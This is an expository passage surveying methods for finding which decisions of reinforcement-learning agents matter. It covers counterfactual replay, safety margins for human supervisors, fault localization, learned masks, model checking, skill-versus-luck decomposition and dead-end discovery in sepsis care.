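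In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) measured this saving in a simulator where a team of agents fights a spreading fire. From each of 32 saved moments, the test replayed one step of the fire with and without one agent's firefighting. The variance of the measured effect was 934 times as large with separate random draws as with shared ones. With separate draws, the firefighting appeared to make the fire worse in 47% of the measurements, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

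Sharing random draws works less well over long rollouts, probably because the two versions of the fire become less alike. When Moghaddasi replayed actions to the end of the episode, even 256 rollouts per action with shared draws were too noisy to rank an agent's 20 actions. Sharing must also leave the probabilities within each rollout unchanged, a condition that *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) states for replays of language-model agents.

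### Turning a fast score into a safety margin

Replay is too slow to use while an agent is running. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card to collect data for two agents in each of two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. They use replay to calibrate a fast score, which they call a proxy criticality, for use while the agent runs.

The score compares the agent's most and least preferred actions. Agents trained with the A3C algorithm output a probability for each action, and their score is the highest log probability minus the lowest. Agents trained with APE-X learn a value for each action, and their score is the highest value minus the lowest.

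For each agent and game, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes and replayed one step from each. They picked half of these steps at random and the other half to cover the range of scores more evenly, because most steps have very low scores. At each replayed step, they measured the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They then smoothed the data across similar scores and found the 95th percentile of true criticality for each score. About 95% of the states with a given score should lose no more than this amount.

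In symbols, the safety margin for a loss tolerance $\zeta$ is

$$s(t,\zeta;\pi) = \max\{\,n : c(t,n';\pi) \le \zeta \ \text{for all } n' \le n\,\}$$

In operation, the method uses the 95th percentile for the current score in place of the unknown $c$. Suppose that for some score this percentile is 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two, 0.7 for four and 1.4 for eight. A user who can accept a loss of 0.5 has a margin of two actions, and one who can accept a loss of 1 has a margin of four. An earlier two-page paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), included the 5% risk of a larger loss in its definition of the margin. The later paper separates the true margin from the estimate.

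The condition on every smaller $n'$ matters because more random actions do not always do more harm. At the robot's junction, the loss is 0.40 after one random step and 0.395 after two. With a tolerance of 0.397, the true margin is therefore zero, but an analyst who tested only two random steps would report a margin of two. Grushin and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in Pong. The APE-X agent sometimes failed to recover after a series of random moves and lost a second point once it was back in control. In some situations, this was more likely after 16 random moves than after 32. They recommend testing more values of $n$ in such cases.

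The fast scores were often wrong about individual states. Many of the Beamrider states with the A3C agent's highest scores had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. These false positives hardly affect the margins, because the 95th percentile depends on the worst cases, but anyone who responds to the score wastes time on them. There were also false negatives in Pong, where the A3C agent's score understated the importance of some situations in the middle of its range. A false negative raises the percentile for every state with the same score, so safe states get small margins along with the dangerous one.

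To test the percentiles, the researchers calculated them from 800 of the steps, after dropping the 5% with the highest scores, and checked them on the other 200. The true criticality exceeded the 95th percentile in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the agent, the game and the number of random actions. These rates are close to the intended 5%, but they are averages over all scores. At any one score, the estimate used the equivalent of only 35 to 51 steps, and the researchers calculate that the real coverage there could be as low as about 85%. They also left the highest-scoring 5% of steps out of the final margins because data there were sparse, and the margins don't cover some of the most extreme scores.

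### Margins before a loss

Small margins can help a supervisor only if they appear before things go wrong. Grushin and colleagues tested this in 100 episodes of Beamrider with each agent. They left out Pong because its agents almost never lost a point. The table gives the average safety margin shortly before the agent was destroyed and over the whole episode.

| Tolerance | Agent | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole episode |
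|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margin was already far below its usual level four steps before the end, while APE-X's was still normal at that point and fell only in the last two steps. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which presents a benchmark based on the Sonic video games, says that a step takes about a fifteenth of a second with the usual Atari setting, in which each action lasts four frames. Four steps therefore take just over a quarter of a second, so a human supervisor could step in only if the game paused for each warning.

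On the step just before a loss, APE-X's score was among its highest 5% in 22% of cases, against 47% for the A3C agent. Flagging steps at random would catch 5% of losses, so both scores did better than chance. True criticality tends to be low when an agent is about to make a fatal mistake, as it was here. Grushin and colleagues expected the fast score to stay high anyway, because an agent that has learned strong preferences in similar situations will usually have strong preferences in this one too, even if they are wrong.

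Someone who watched only the flagged steps would miss 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of APE-X's. Even the losses they caught may not be preventable, since the experiment did not test whether one correct move a step before the end can still save the ship.

The supervisor would also see many false alarms. In an episode of 2,000 steps that ends in a single loss, a 5% threshold flags about 100 steps, and at most one of them immediately precedes the loss. A guarantee that holds 95% of the time still allows the expected loss to exceed the tolerance in up to 95 of the 1,900 unflagged steps.

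Watching only flagged steps also doesn't show how many dangerous steps go unflagged. To estimate this, a supervisor has to check some unflagged steps at random, as Grushin and colleagues did when they picked half of their calibration steps without regard to the score.

### Good predictions can hide bad comparisons

Replay can also check the action values that analysts use to calculate scores. Moghaddasi tested critics, the neural networks that estimate values during training, in the wildfire simulator. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) each choose among 20 actions at every step. Moghaddasi calculated each action's advantage from the critic's predictions and compared it with the advantage measured by replaying the episode to its end with each of the 20 actions.

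The four critics' predictions accounted for 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return. But the advantages they assigned were 9 to 16 times as large as those measured with 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times as large as those measured with 64 replays at moments earlier in the episode. Noise in the replays makes small effects look bigger, so measuring with few replays understates the critics' error.

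The spread of a fire affects the return far more than any one agent's action does. A critic can therefore predict the return well from the state of the fire and still be wrong about the differences between actions, which are all that a criticality score uses. These errors could change the ranking of states, because they did not exaggerate every difference by the same factor. Moghaddasi examined 64 cases for each critic. In 19 to 47 of them, depending on the critic, all 20 actions gave the same return in every replay, yet the critic still rated some actions above others. A score based on the critic's values would be above zero in these states, even though the choice of action made no difference in the replays.

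### What a faithful replay requires

A replay measures the effect of a choice only if the restored state behaves like the original. Moghaddasi's snapshots include the fire, the agents' positions, their water supplies and timers, what each agent has observed and done, and the state of the random number generator. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* adds the state of any tools the agent uses, along with counters and stored observations.

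Standard software does not save all of this by default. According to a note in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, an interface to Atari games, restoring a state saved with the ordinary command will not give an identical environment, because the command leaves out the random number generator unless the user asks for it. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* shows why the generator matters: by default, the games repeat the agent's previous action in a quarter of frames instead of carrying out its new choice. Grushin and colleagues treat Pong and Beamrider as deterministic, which is correct only with this repetition switched off.

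Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured how much such an omission can matter. They used a test environment for language-model agents in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference between two runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored each one in a new process with the same random seed, and compared what followed with the original run. Although the snapshots matched byte for byte, the restored run diverged from the original for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

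The snapshots did not record how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. A restored run started the sequence over, so different tool calls failed than in the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored this position, all 24 states matched the original at both failure rates. Replaying the recorded actions from the beginning with the same seed also worked, because this advances the random number generator to the same position.

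Two common checks would have missed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot matched in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final result of the task never changed because the script kept retrying failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing restored runs with an original or independently rebuilt run and publishing the rate of agreement. They did not measure whether such divergence changes a real model's behavior.

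How exact a replay has to be depends on its purpose. True criticality is an average, so rollouts used to estimate it can have different random events from the original run, as long as those events occur with the right probabilities. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this weaker standard to define when an environment is suitable for replay. To show what another action would have led to in one particular run, a replay must repeat that run's random events.

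The agreement among the five copies becomes a problem when estimating an average. If every replay of the robot's cliff path starts from the same random number, 100 rollouts will all deliver the parcel or all fail. The standard deviation will be zero, so a stopping rule like that of Grushin and colleagues will be met after ten rollouts. Moghaddasi avoids this by drawing new random events for each repetition and sharing them only among the actions being compared.

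The agent can also be a source of randomness. The APE-X software adds a little noise to the action values even after training. Grushin and colleagues nevertheless measured the return under the agent's own policy only once per state, reasoning that the games were deterministic. That single return may have been unusually high or low, and more rollouts with random actions would not correct the error. The outputs of models that run on another company's servers can be even harder to reproduce. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same seed, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched.

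Some restores fail without warning. In a second test environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the old data in memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. Every rollout after such a failure starts from the wrong state, so running more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

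## Ranking decisions across a whole policy

Replaying every choice would take a great deal of computation for a policy that passes through thousands of states, so methods that rank all of a policy's decisions have to share computation across states. Some randomly change actions in many runs and identify which changes correlate with failure, so each run gives evidence about every state it visits. Others train a neural network to pick out important steps or calculate the ranking from a complete model of the environment.

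### Treating a policy like a faulty program

Software engineers often look for a bug by running a program on many test inputs and recording which lines run in each test. They suspect lines that run often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, apply this technique, fault localization, to trained policies. They replace some of a policy's actions with a default action, such as repeating the previous action or acting at random, and treat each replacement as a possible bug. The user also sets a condition for success, such as earning more than a certain reward. The method then has four steps:

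1. Run the policy. On the first visit to each state, replace its action with the default with a fixed probability, and stick to that decision if the run returns to the state.
2. Mark the run as a pass or a fail.
3. After many runs, count the passes and fails for each state, separating runs that kept the policy's action there from runs that used the default. Leave out runs that never visited the state.
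4. Turn the four counts into a score and sort the states.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 such runs. The default is Right at the junction and lane A on the road, and it replaces the robot's own action half the time. The expected counts are:

| State | Own action, delivered | Own action, failed | Default, delivered | Default, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 455 | 45 | 50 | 450 |
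| Road | 225 | 25 | 230 | 20 |

Pouget and colleagues use four scoring formulas from software testing. One of them, Ochiai, can be written as

$$\text{Ochiai}(s) = \frac{d_f}{\sqrt{(d_f + o_f)(d_f + d_p)}}$$

where $d_f$ and $d_p$ are the failed and successful runs with the default action and $o_f$ is the failed runs with the policy's own action. The junction scores $450/\sqrt{495 \times 500} = 0.90$ and the road $20/\sqrt{45 \times 250} = 0.19$.

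This version treats the default action as the possible cause of failure. The definitions printed in the paper treat the policy's own action that way instead, which would score the junction at 0.09 and the road at 0.24, ranking the trivial choice first. The experiments presumably used the version given here, since their top-ranked states include those where a balancing pole is about to fall.

Ochiai can give a choice a high score just because it lies on a losing path. Suppose the cliff path splits into two equally dangerous tracks, and the default swaps one for the other in half of the 500 runs that get there. On each track, 225 of 250 runs fail, so the choice makes no difference, yet it scores 0.67. Tarantula, another of the formulas, compares the default's share of all failures with its share of all successes. It gives this choice a neutral 0.5, the junction 0.90 and the road 0.47. A score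 below 0.5 means that the default did better than the policy. Pouget and colleagues combine several formulas because none works best on every problem.

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the formulas with an estimate of each decision's average causal effect:

$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t}\big[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected return from the start of the run if the agent takes $a_t$ at step $t$ and otherwise follows its policy. The second is the same quantity with a random action $a'_t$ at that step. For a state that every run reaches, the score equals the true criticality for one random step, so the junction scores 0.40. The choice between the two cliff tracks scores zero.

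### Pruning the policy

There is no known correct ranking to compare against, so Pouget and colleagues test a ranking by pruning the policy. They keep the policy's own actions in the top-ranked states, use the default action everywhere else, and measure how much of the original return remains. If the robot keeps only its decision at the junction, it goes Left, takes lane A by default and delivers with probability 0.92. The probability is only 0.10 if it keeps just its decision on the road, because it then goes Right at the junction by default.

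The table shows how much of the original policy it took to recover 90% of the return in six tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in MiniGrid, it finds its way through a gap in a wall. The other four tasks are Atari games.

| Task | States kept, ranked | States kept, random order | Steps using the policy, ranked | Steps using the policy, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
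| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

In Demon Attack, the pruned policy keeps the original actions in only a fifth of the states, but the agent spends 98% of its steps in those states. Pruning recovered 90% of the return in 17 of the 23 Atari games, and in 13 of those 17 the agent followed its original policy in at least 84% of steps. The results for CartPole and Pong are much stronger evidence that few decisions matter than the results for most of the other games. They also look somewhat better than they should, because Pouget and colleagues report the best of the four formulas at each point, with no equivalent selection for the random ranking.

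In the other six games, pruning never recovered 90% of the return. The test runs had missed many of the states that the pruned policies later reached, and the method ranks unvisited states lowest. Pouget and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar states. For Breakout, they described each state by the positions of the ball and paddle instead of a shrunken image. This raised the share of states kept from 10% to 40% but cut the share of steps that used the original policy from 54% to 41%.

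McNamee and Chockler ran the same test in 20 gridworlds where the agent has to avoid lava. Overall, their causal ranking did about as well as fault localization. This is probably because pruning depends only on the order of the states, so inaccurate estimates of effect size can still give good results. McNamee and Chockler argue that their measure is still preferable because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

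Pruning cannot show whether a ranking finds an agent's mistakes. The robot does better without its decision on the road, so a ranking scores better on a pruning test if it puts this mistake last. Misranking a rare emergency hardly changes the score, because the emergency has little effect on the average return. The results also depend on the default action. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default in CartPole were pushing right, states where the pole leans left would look more important than their mirror images.

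A comparison of a strong and a weak CartPole policy suggests that mistakes are often in lower-ranked states. The two policies chose the same action in 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states and differed mostly further down the ranking. Some of that agreement must be chance, since CartPole has only two actions, but a developer who checked only the top-ranked states would have missed most of the differences between the policies.

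### Predicting the return from a recording

Some methods learn from recorded runs without changing any actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, train a model to predict the final reward of an episode from its states and actions. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs, then uses the similarities between steps and between episodes to give each step a single value $f_t$. For a continuous reward, the prediction is a weighted sum of these values:

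$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

The weight $w_t$ is used as the importance of step $t$. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so each one applies to a position, such as the fortieth step, rather than a particular state. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues add the steps most closely correlated with the heavily weighted ones. *PolicyGuard* (2026) builds on this method to defend agents against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave.

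A step can predict the result without affecting it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, in which the paddle misses the ball. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, and the highlighted steps may only show that the point was already lost. Similarly, a picture of the robot at the bottom of the cliff would predict failure perfectly, but by then the robot has no useful choice left.

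Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do without actions altogether. Their method, the Deep State Identifier, uses one network to predict the return from video frames and another, the detector, to give each frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the detector to minimize

$$\lambda_s L\big(G(s \circ m), y\big) + \lambda_r \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_v L\big(G(s \circ (1-m)), y\big)$$

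Here $s$ is the sequence of frames, $m$ the weights, $G$ the return predictor, $y$ the actual return and $L$ the prediction error. The $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. The first term requires the highlighted frames to be enough to predict the return, the second keeps their number small, and the third requires the remaining frames to predict the return badly.

The detector learned to take context into account. In a gridworld where the agent needs a key to reach a locked room, it gave frames around the opening of an ordinary door an average score of 81 out of 100 when the agent had the key and 67 when it didn't. But it detects frames that carry information, whether or not the agent's choice there matters. When Liu and colleagues also trained it to distinguish two policies that both reached the goal, it highlighted the frames in which one of them entered a wrong room, but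 it could just as easily have highlighted a harmless habit.

### Learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a network by interfering with the agent during its runs. At each step, this network, the mask, either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a different one chosen at random. The aim is to randomize many steps without changing the agent's expected total reward $\eta$:

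$$\min_\theta \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\big| \quad \text{with an average masking rate of at least } c$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the same policy with the mask in place. Without the minimum rate $c$, the mask could meet the goal by never interfering. After training, a state counts as important if the mask usually does not interfere there. The method must run the environment and query the agent for its actions, but it does not need the agent's action values.

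Unlike a return predictor, the mask should not mark the end of a game that is already lost, since random actions there change nothing. It can also mark states where the agent acts badly. On the road with a third, terrible lane, replacing the agent's action raises the chance of delivery from 0.10 to 0.91. Because this changes the reward so much, a mask trained on this road alone should leave the agent's action in place and mark the state as important, even though the state's true criticality is negative.

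However, gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose random actions raise the expected return by 0.3 in one state and lower it by 0.3 in another. If these effects are additive, a mask that randomizes both states leaves the expected return unchanged, so both look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Across their ten tasks, the mask changed the agents' reward by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

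A redesign in *RICE* (2024) trains the mask much faster and identifies important steps about as accurately as the original. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also interferes with runs by adding shifts to the agent's actions. It then learns a simpler causal model that must respond to these shifts as the full system does. This approach revealed behavioral patterns and biases in two trained agents.

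### Disturbing the top-ranked steps

Researchers usually test these learned rankings by making the agent act at random in the steps that rank highest. Guo and colleagues take the top $K$ steps of a recorded game and find the longest unbroken sequence among them. They replay the game up to that point, take random actions for the length of the sequence and then return control to the agent. Cheng and colleagues write the resulting score so that higher is better:

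$$\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

Here $d$ is the change in final reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the sequence and $L$ the length of the game. If 10 random steps in a 200-step game change the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3$. If the same change takes 20 steps, the score is 1.6.

StateMask had the highest scores in all ten tasks. Cheng and colleagues also measured how far an agent's win rate fell when they disturbed 10% of its steps. In Pong, it fell by 85 percentage points for steps selected using StateMask, 63 for EDGE, 36 for a ranking by best minus average action value, and 0.4 for a ranking by state value alone. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the drops were 83, 70, 72 and 77 points respectively, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points, so StateMask's lead there is uncertain.

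In their Pong experiments, Liu and colleagues also disturbed 30 randomly chosen frames as a control. The table shows the percentage-point change in win rate for policies that were not used to train the detector.

| How the new policy differed | 30 random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −63.3 | −30.7 | −85.5 |
| Amount of training | −50.2 | −30.6 | −83.7 |
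| Network architecture | −49.9 | −39.6 | −76.5 |

The single-policy detector lowered the win rate by 78 points on the policy it was trained on, but it chose frames worse than random selection on new policies. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own range of states, so a detector needs examples from several policies to generalize.

In a similar Pong experiment by Guo and colleagues, EDGE lowered the win rate by 65 points, and four competing methods lowered it by 20 to 30. Disturbing random frames in the control did more damage than those four methods and nearly as much as EDGE. The comparison is rough because the agents and procedures may have differed, but it shows that a large drop in performance is weak evidence without a random baseline.

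The disturbance score also has limitations. It examines only the longest unbroken sequence, so it can miss a single decisive step elsewhere in the game. It uses the absolute change in reward, so it counts an improvement as heavily as a loss. Because it disturbs many steps together, it shows that the sequence matters but cannot identify which step matters.

Guo and colleagues chose the steps for their attack from games that the agent had won, so the attack shows which steps protect a win but provides little evidence about what causes a loss. For losses, they replayed each lost game up to ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. They saved the actions that turned a loss into a win and had the agent use them in later games, and its win rate in Pong rose by 2.75 points. Cheng and colleagues instead retrained agents from the start of the critical steps, and win rates in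 four games rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

### Comparing with human labels

Researchers can also check whether a ranking agrees with human judgment. Liu and colleagues labeled the frames in their gridworld that they considered critical, such as those just before the agent picks up the key or opens a door. The detector reached an F1 score of 80%, which combines the share of highlighted frames that were correct with the share of labeled frames that were found. But a version trained only to keep the return predictable still scored 69%, even though it gave high confidence to every state. The labels probably covered a large share of the frames, which makes the 80% less impressive.

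Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout in which four methods had highlighted the critical steps. 71% said StateMask best matched their intuition when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% said so when it was weaker. The explanations seemed plausible, but people can make the same mistakes as a method. For example, they may agree that a dramatic miss was the key moment even though the error came earlier.

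People also tend to label what the task requires, but some states are critical only because of a particular policy's faults. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would improve performance most. In one of its tasks, some early states, before the agent reached a key, became critical because of flaws in the starting policy. The paper's method, which uses a language model to assign credit to actions, found some of these states. A simpler method that asked a language model directly missed them, even though its instructions described the policy.

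*Critical-State RL* (2026), which deals with language-model agents that use tools, also defines critical states relative to a policy. Its definition requires a success or failure signal that is specific to the state and available within a few turns. Without this time limit, the final return could serve as the signal for any state, and the definition would exclude almost no states.

### Calculating importance from a model

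When a complete model of the environment is available, an analyst can calculate a ranking instead of estimating it. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use model checking, a technique that calculates the probability that a system meets a formal requirement. For each state, they work out two estimates of the chance of staying safe. The optimistic estimate $e_{\text{opt}}$ assumes the best possible choices wherever the policy's decision is still unknown, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst. A state's importance is the largest difference that its choice of action can make to the optimistic estimate:

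$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\big(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\big)$$

At the start, this is best minus worst under the best policy, with the probability of safety in place of the return. The test then repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability, and as unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls short.
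3. Stop if the two estimates are nearly equal in every state.
4. Otherwise, ask the policy what it does in the highest-ranked states, delete the other actions there from the model and start again.

Suppose a failed delivery counts as a safety violation and the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.90. On the road, the pessimistic and optimistic estimates are 0.90 and 0.92, so that state is known to be safe without querying the policy. At the junction they are 0.10 and 0.92, which gives it a rank of 0.82. A single query shows that the robot goes Left there. This raises the pessimistic estimate to 0.90, so the junction is also safe.

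If the required probability is 0.91, the verdict depends on the choice of lane, which has a rank of only 0.02. After the query at the junction, the estimates in each state are 0.90 and 0.92. Pranger and colleagues stop when the difference is below 0.05, so their test would end without a verdict. A smaller tolerance would lead to a second query, which would show that the robot takes lane B and that both states are therefore unsafe.

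The ranking changes as testing reveals more about the policy. Suppose the cliff path were as good as lane B, with a 0.90 chance of delivery. The junction would then start with a rank of 0.02. If testing showed that the robot always took the much worse third lane, the junction's rank would jump to 0.80, because avoiding the road would now matter. Finding an unsafe decision can therefore raise the rank of the states that lead to it.

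Pranger and colleagues first tested the method in a gridworld where slippery tiles surround a patch of lava. The gridworld has 196 states, one for each combination of 49 squares and four directions. After 33 queries to one policy, the method had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing queries at random took nearly 196. This first policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

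A drone task had 25,517 states and five levels of wind noise. At the three lower levels, the policies were safe in every state from which the drone could stay safe. At the two highest levels, the method found 15 and 775 states where the policy acted unsafely although a safe choice existed. At the lowest noise level, the test took 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds with random queries.

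One experiment on the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, grouped similar high-ranked states and tested 20% of each group. If one tested state failed, the whole group counted as unsafe. With an average of 25 states per group, this needed up to five times fewer tests than checking states one by one. However, the guarantee no longer holds, because an untested state in a group marked safe may still be unsafe. Larger groups also cause more safe states to be wrongly counted as unsafe, which leads to extra testing around the unsafe areas.

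The method's main drawback is that someone has to build a model by listing the states and supplying the probability of every transition. In Skiing, this meant describing the game by the skier's position, tilt and speed instead of its images. The method then has to recalculate the estimates for the entire model in each round, and it works only for deterministic policies. Its guarantees hold for the model, so an error in the transition probabilities can make an unsafe policy look safe.

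Choosing queries carefully saves the most time when queries are slow. In the drone task, the queries took about 0.02 seconds in total, while calculating the estimates took 74 seconds. With a policy this fast, an analyst could query it in every state and check the result once. *COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a policy that maintains a network of bridges, and checks the system formed by the policy and its environment across 22,394 reachable states. It then ranks the policy's inputs instead of its states, and finds that the year and the position in the four-year budget cycle influence decisions most.

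A method with a known model can also explain events other than the final reward. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) uses the known transition probabilities to calculate how much each action in a recorded run mattered for a property the user chooses. EDGE has to learn a predictor first and can explain only the final reward.

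## Tracing a failure back to earlier states

Ranking decisions across a whole policy shows which ones matter on average, but diagnosing a failed run requires finding when that run went wrong. Besides critical states, which are marked by a large action gap, one can look for precursors and dead ends. A precursor is a state that comes before a failure and signals that it has become more likely, whether or not the agent can still prevent it. A dead end is a state from which the agent will fail whatever it does.

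Scores that measure the gap between action values cannot detect dead ends. If the delivery robot has slid into a ravine, every action has a value of 0, so best minus worst, best minus average and variance are all 0. They are also 0 on a wide, empty road where every action leads to a delivery. An alarm that used only the gap would switch off when failure became certain. The state value distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the ravine and 1 on the road.

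### Separating mistakes from bad luck

Suppose the robot takes a longer route, makes five choices and fails to deliver. The table lists each state's value under the best policy, which is the highest possible chance of delivery from that state.

| Step | State value | Value of the action taken | Error | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
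| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.60 | −0.35 |

The error is the advantage of the action taken. The luck is the value of the next state the robot reached, minus the value of the action. At step 2, for example, the robot gave up a 0.95 chance of delivery by taking an action with a value of 0.60. It then reached a state with a value of 0.50, 0.10 below that action's average result.

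Errors and luck add up to −0.95, exactly the difference between the return of 0 and the starting value of 0.95. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show that such a split exists for every run. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, and give nature an advantage of its own, $B_t$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t] - V(s_t)$$

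$$B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t]$$

Adding $\gamma B_t$ to the agent's advantage cancels the expectation and leaves $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. In the discounted sum of these terms over a run, every state value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the rewards and the starting value remain:

$$G_0 - V(s_0) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathrm{Adv}_t + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1} B_t$$

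Pan and Schölkopf give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets with the same expected value. If one of them wins, the gain is all luck. Pan and Schölkopf separate skill from luck to help agents learn from runs that other policies produced, but the same separation explains a single failure equally well.

The result depends on which policy's values are used. In the robot's original failed run, where it went Left and took lane B, the best policy's values give a shortfall of 0.92, of which 0.02 comes from the wrong lane and 0.90 from bad luck. Under the robot's own policy, the starting value is 0.90 and the whole shortfall counts as luck, because mistakes that a fixed policy always makes have an advantage of zero.

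A correct sum also doesn't show that the value estimates are accurate. If the luck at each step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the estimated action value, the terms add up correctly for any estimates. Terms from a badly trained critic would also add up, but they would attribute the failure to the wrong steps.

A developer debugging the policy would start at step 2, which has the largest error. A developer who looked only at drops in state value would also investigate step 3, where the chance of success fell by 0.20 although the robot did nothing wrong.

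A monitor has to intervene by step 4, the last point at which the robot could still escape. The error there was smaller in absolute terms than the one at step 2, but it removed five-sixths of the remaining chance, compared with just over a third at step 2. An alarm set to trigger when the state value falls below 0.60 would sound at step 3, leaving two choices in which to act. It could not sound at step 2 because the state value was still high.

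The errors at steps 2 and 4 are both candidate causes of this particular failure. We can't determine from the table which one caused it, because the better action at step 2 might also have failed with the same random events.

### Dead ends in intensive care

With a complete model, an analyst can calculate which states make failure unavoidable, as in the model-checking work on unsafe states. But hospitals have only records of past patients and cannot try dangerous treatments to learn more. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for this situation, called dead-end discovery, and applies it to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

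The method learns two sets of action values, $Q_D$ and $Q_R$, from the same records, without discounting. The reward for $Q_D$ is −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the reward for $Q_R$ is +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

The return behind $Q_D$ is −1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of death with a minus sign in front. The best policy for this reward makes the expected return as high as possible, which means making death as unlikely as possible. It follows that $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the minimum probability of death after treatment $a$, assuming the best treatment from then on. Fatemi and colleagues break it into three parts:

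$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the treatment leads directly to a dead end, $F_D$ is the probability of immediate death, and $M_D$ is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best care. In the five-step run, where failure replaces death, $-Q_D^*$ is 0.40 for the action taken at step 2, 0.95 for the action taken at step 4, and 1 for every action at step 5.

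An ordinary model trained to predict death would instead estimate the risk under the treatments doctors usually give. On the road with a terrible third lane, the badly trained policy always takes that lane, so such a model would predict failure with probability 0.90. The minimum probability of failure there is 0.08, because lane A is still available.

$Q_D$ also gives a rule for limiting dangerous treatments:

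$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

If a treatment has an 80% chance of causing death or a dead end, a policy that follows this rule will choose it at most 20% of the time. The rule would have allowed the robot's action at step 4 at most 5% of the time. But it would have allowed the mistake at step 2 up to 60% of the time, because the limit depends on how dangerous an action is, not on whether a much safer one is available. In a dead end, the rule excludes every action, so no policy can follow it there.

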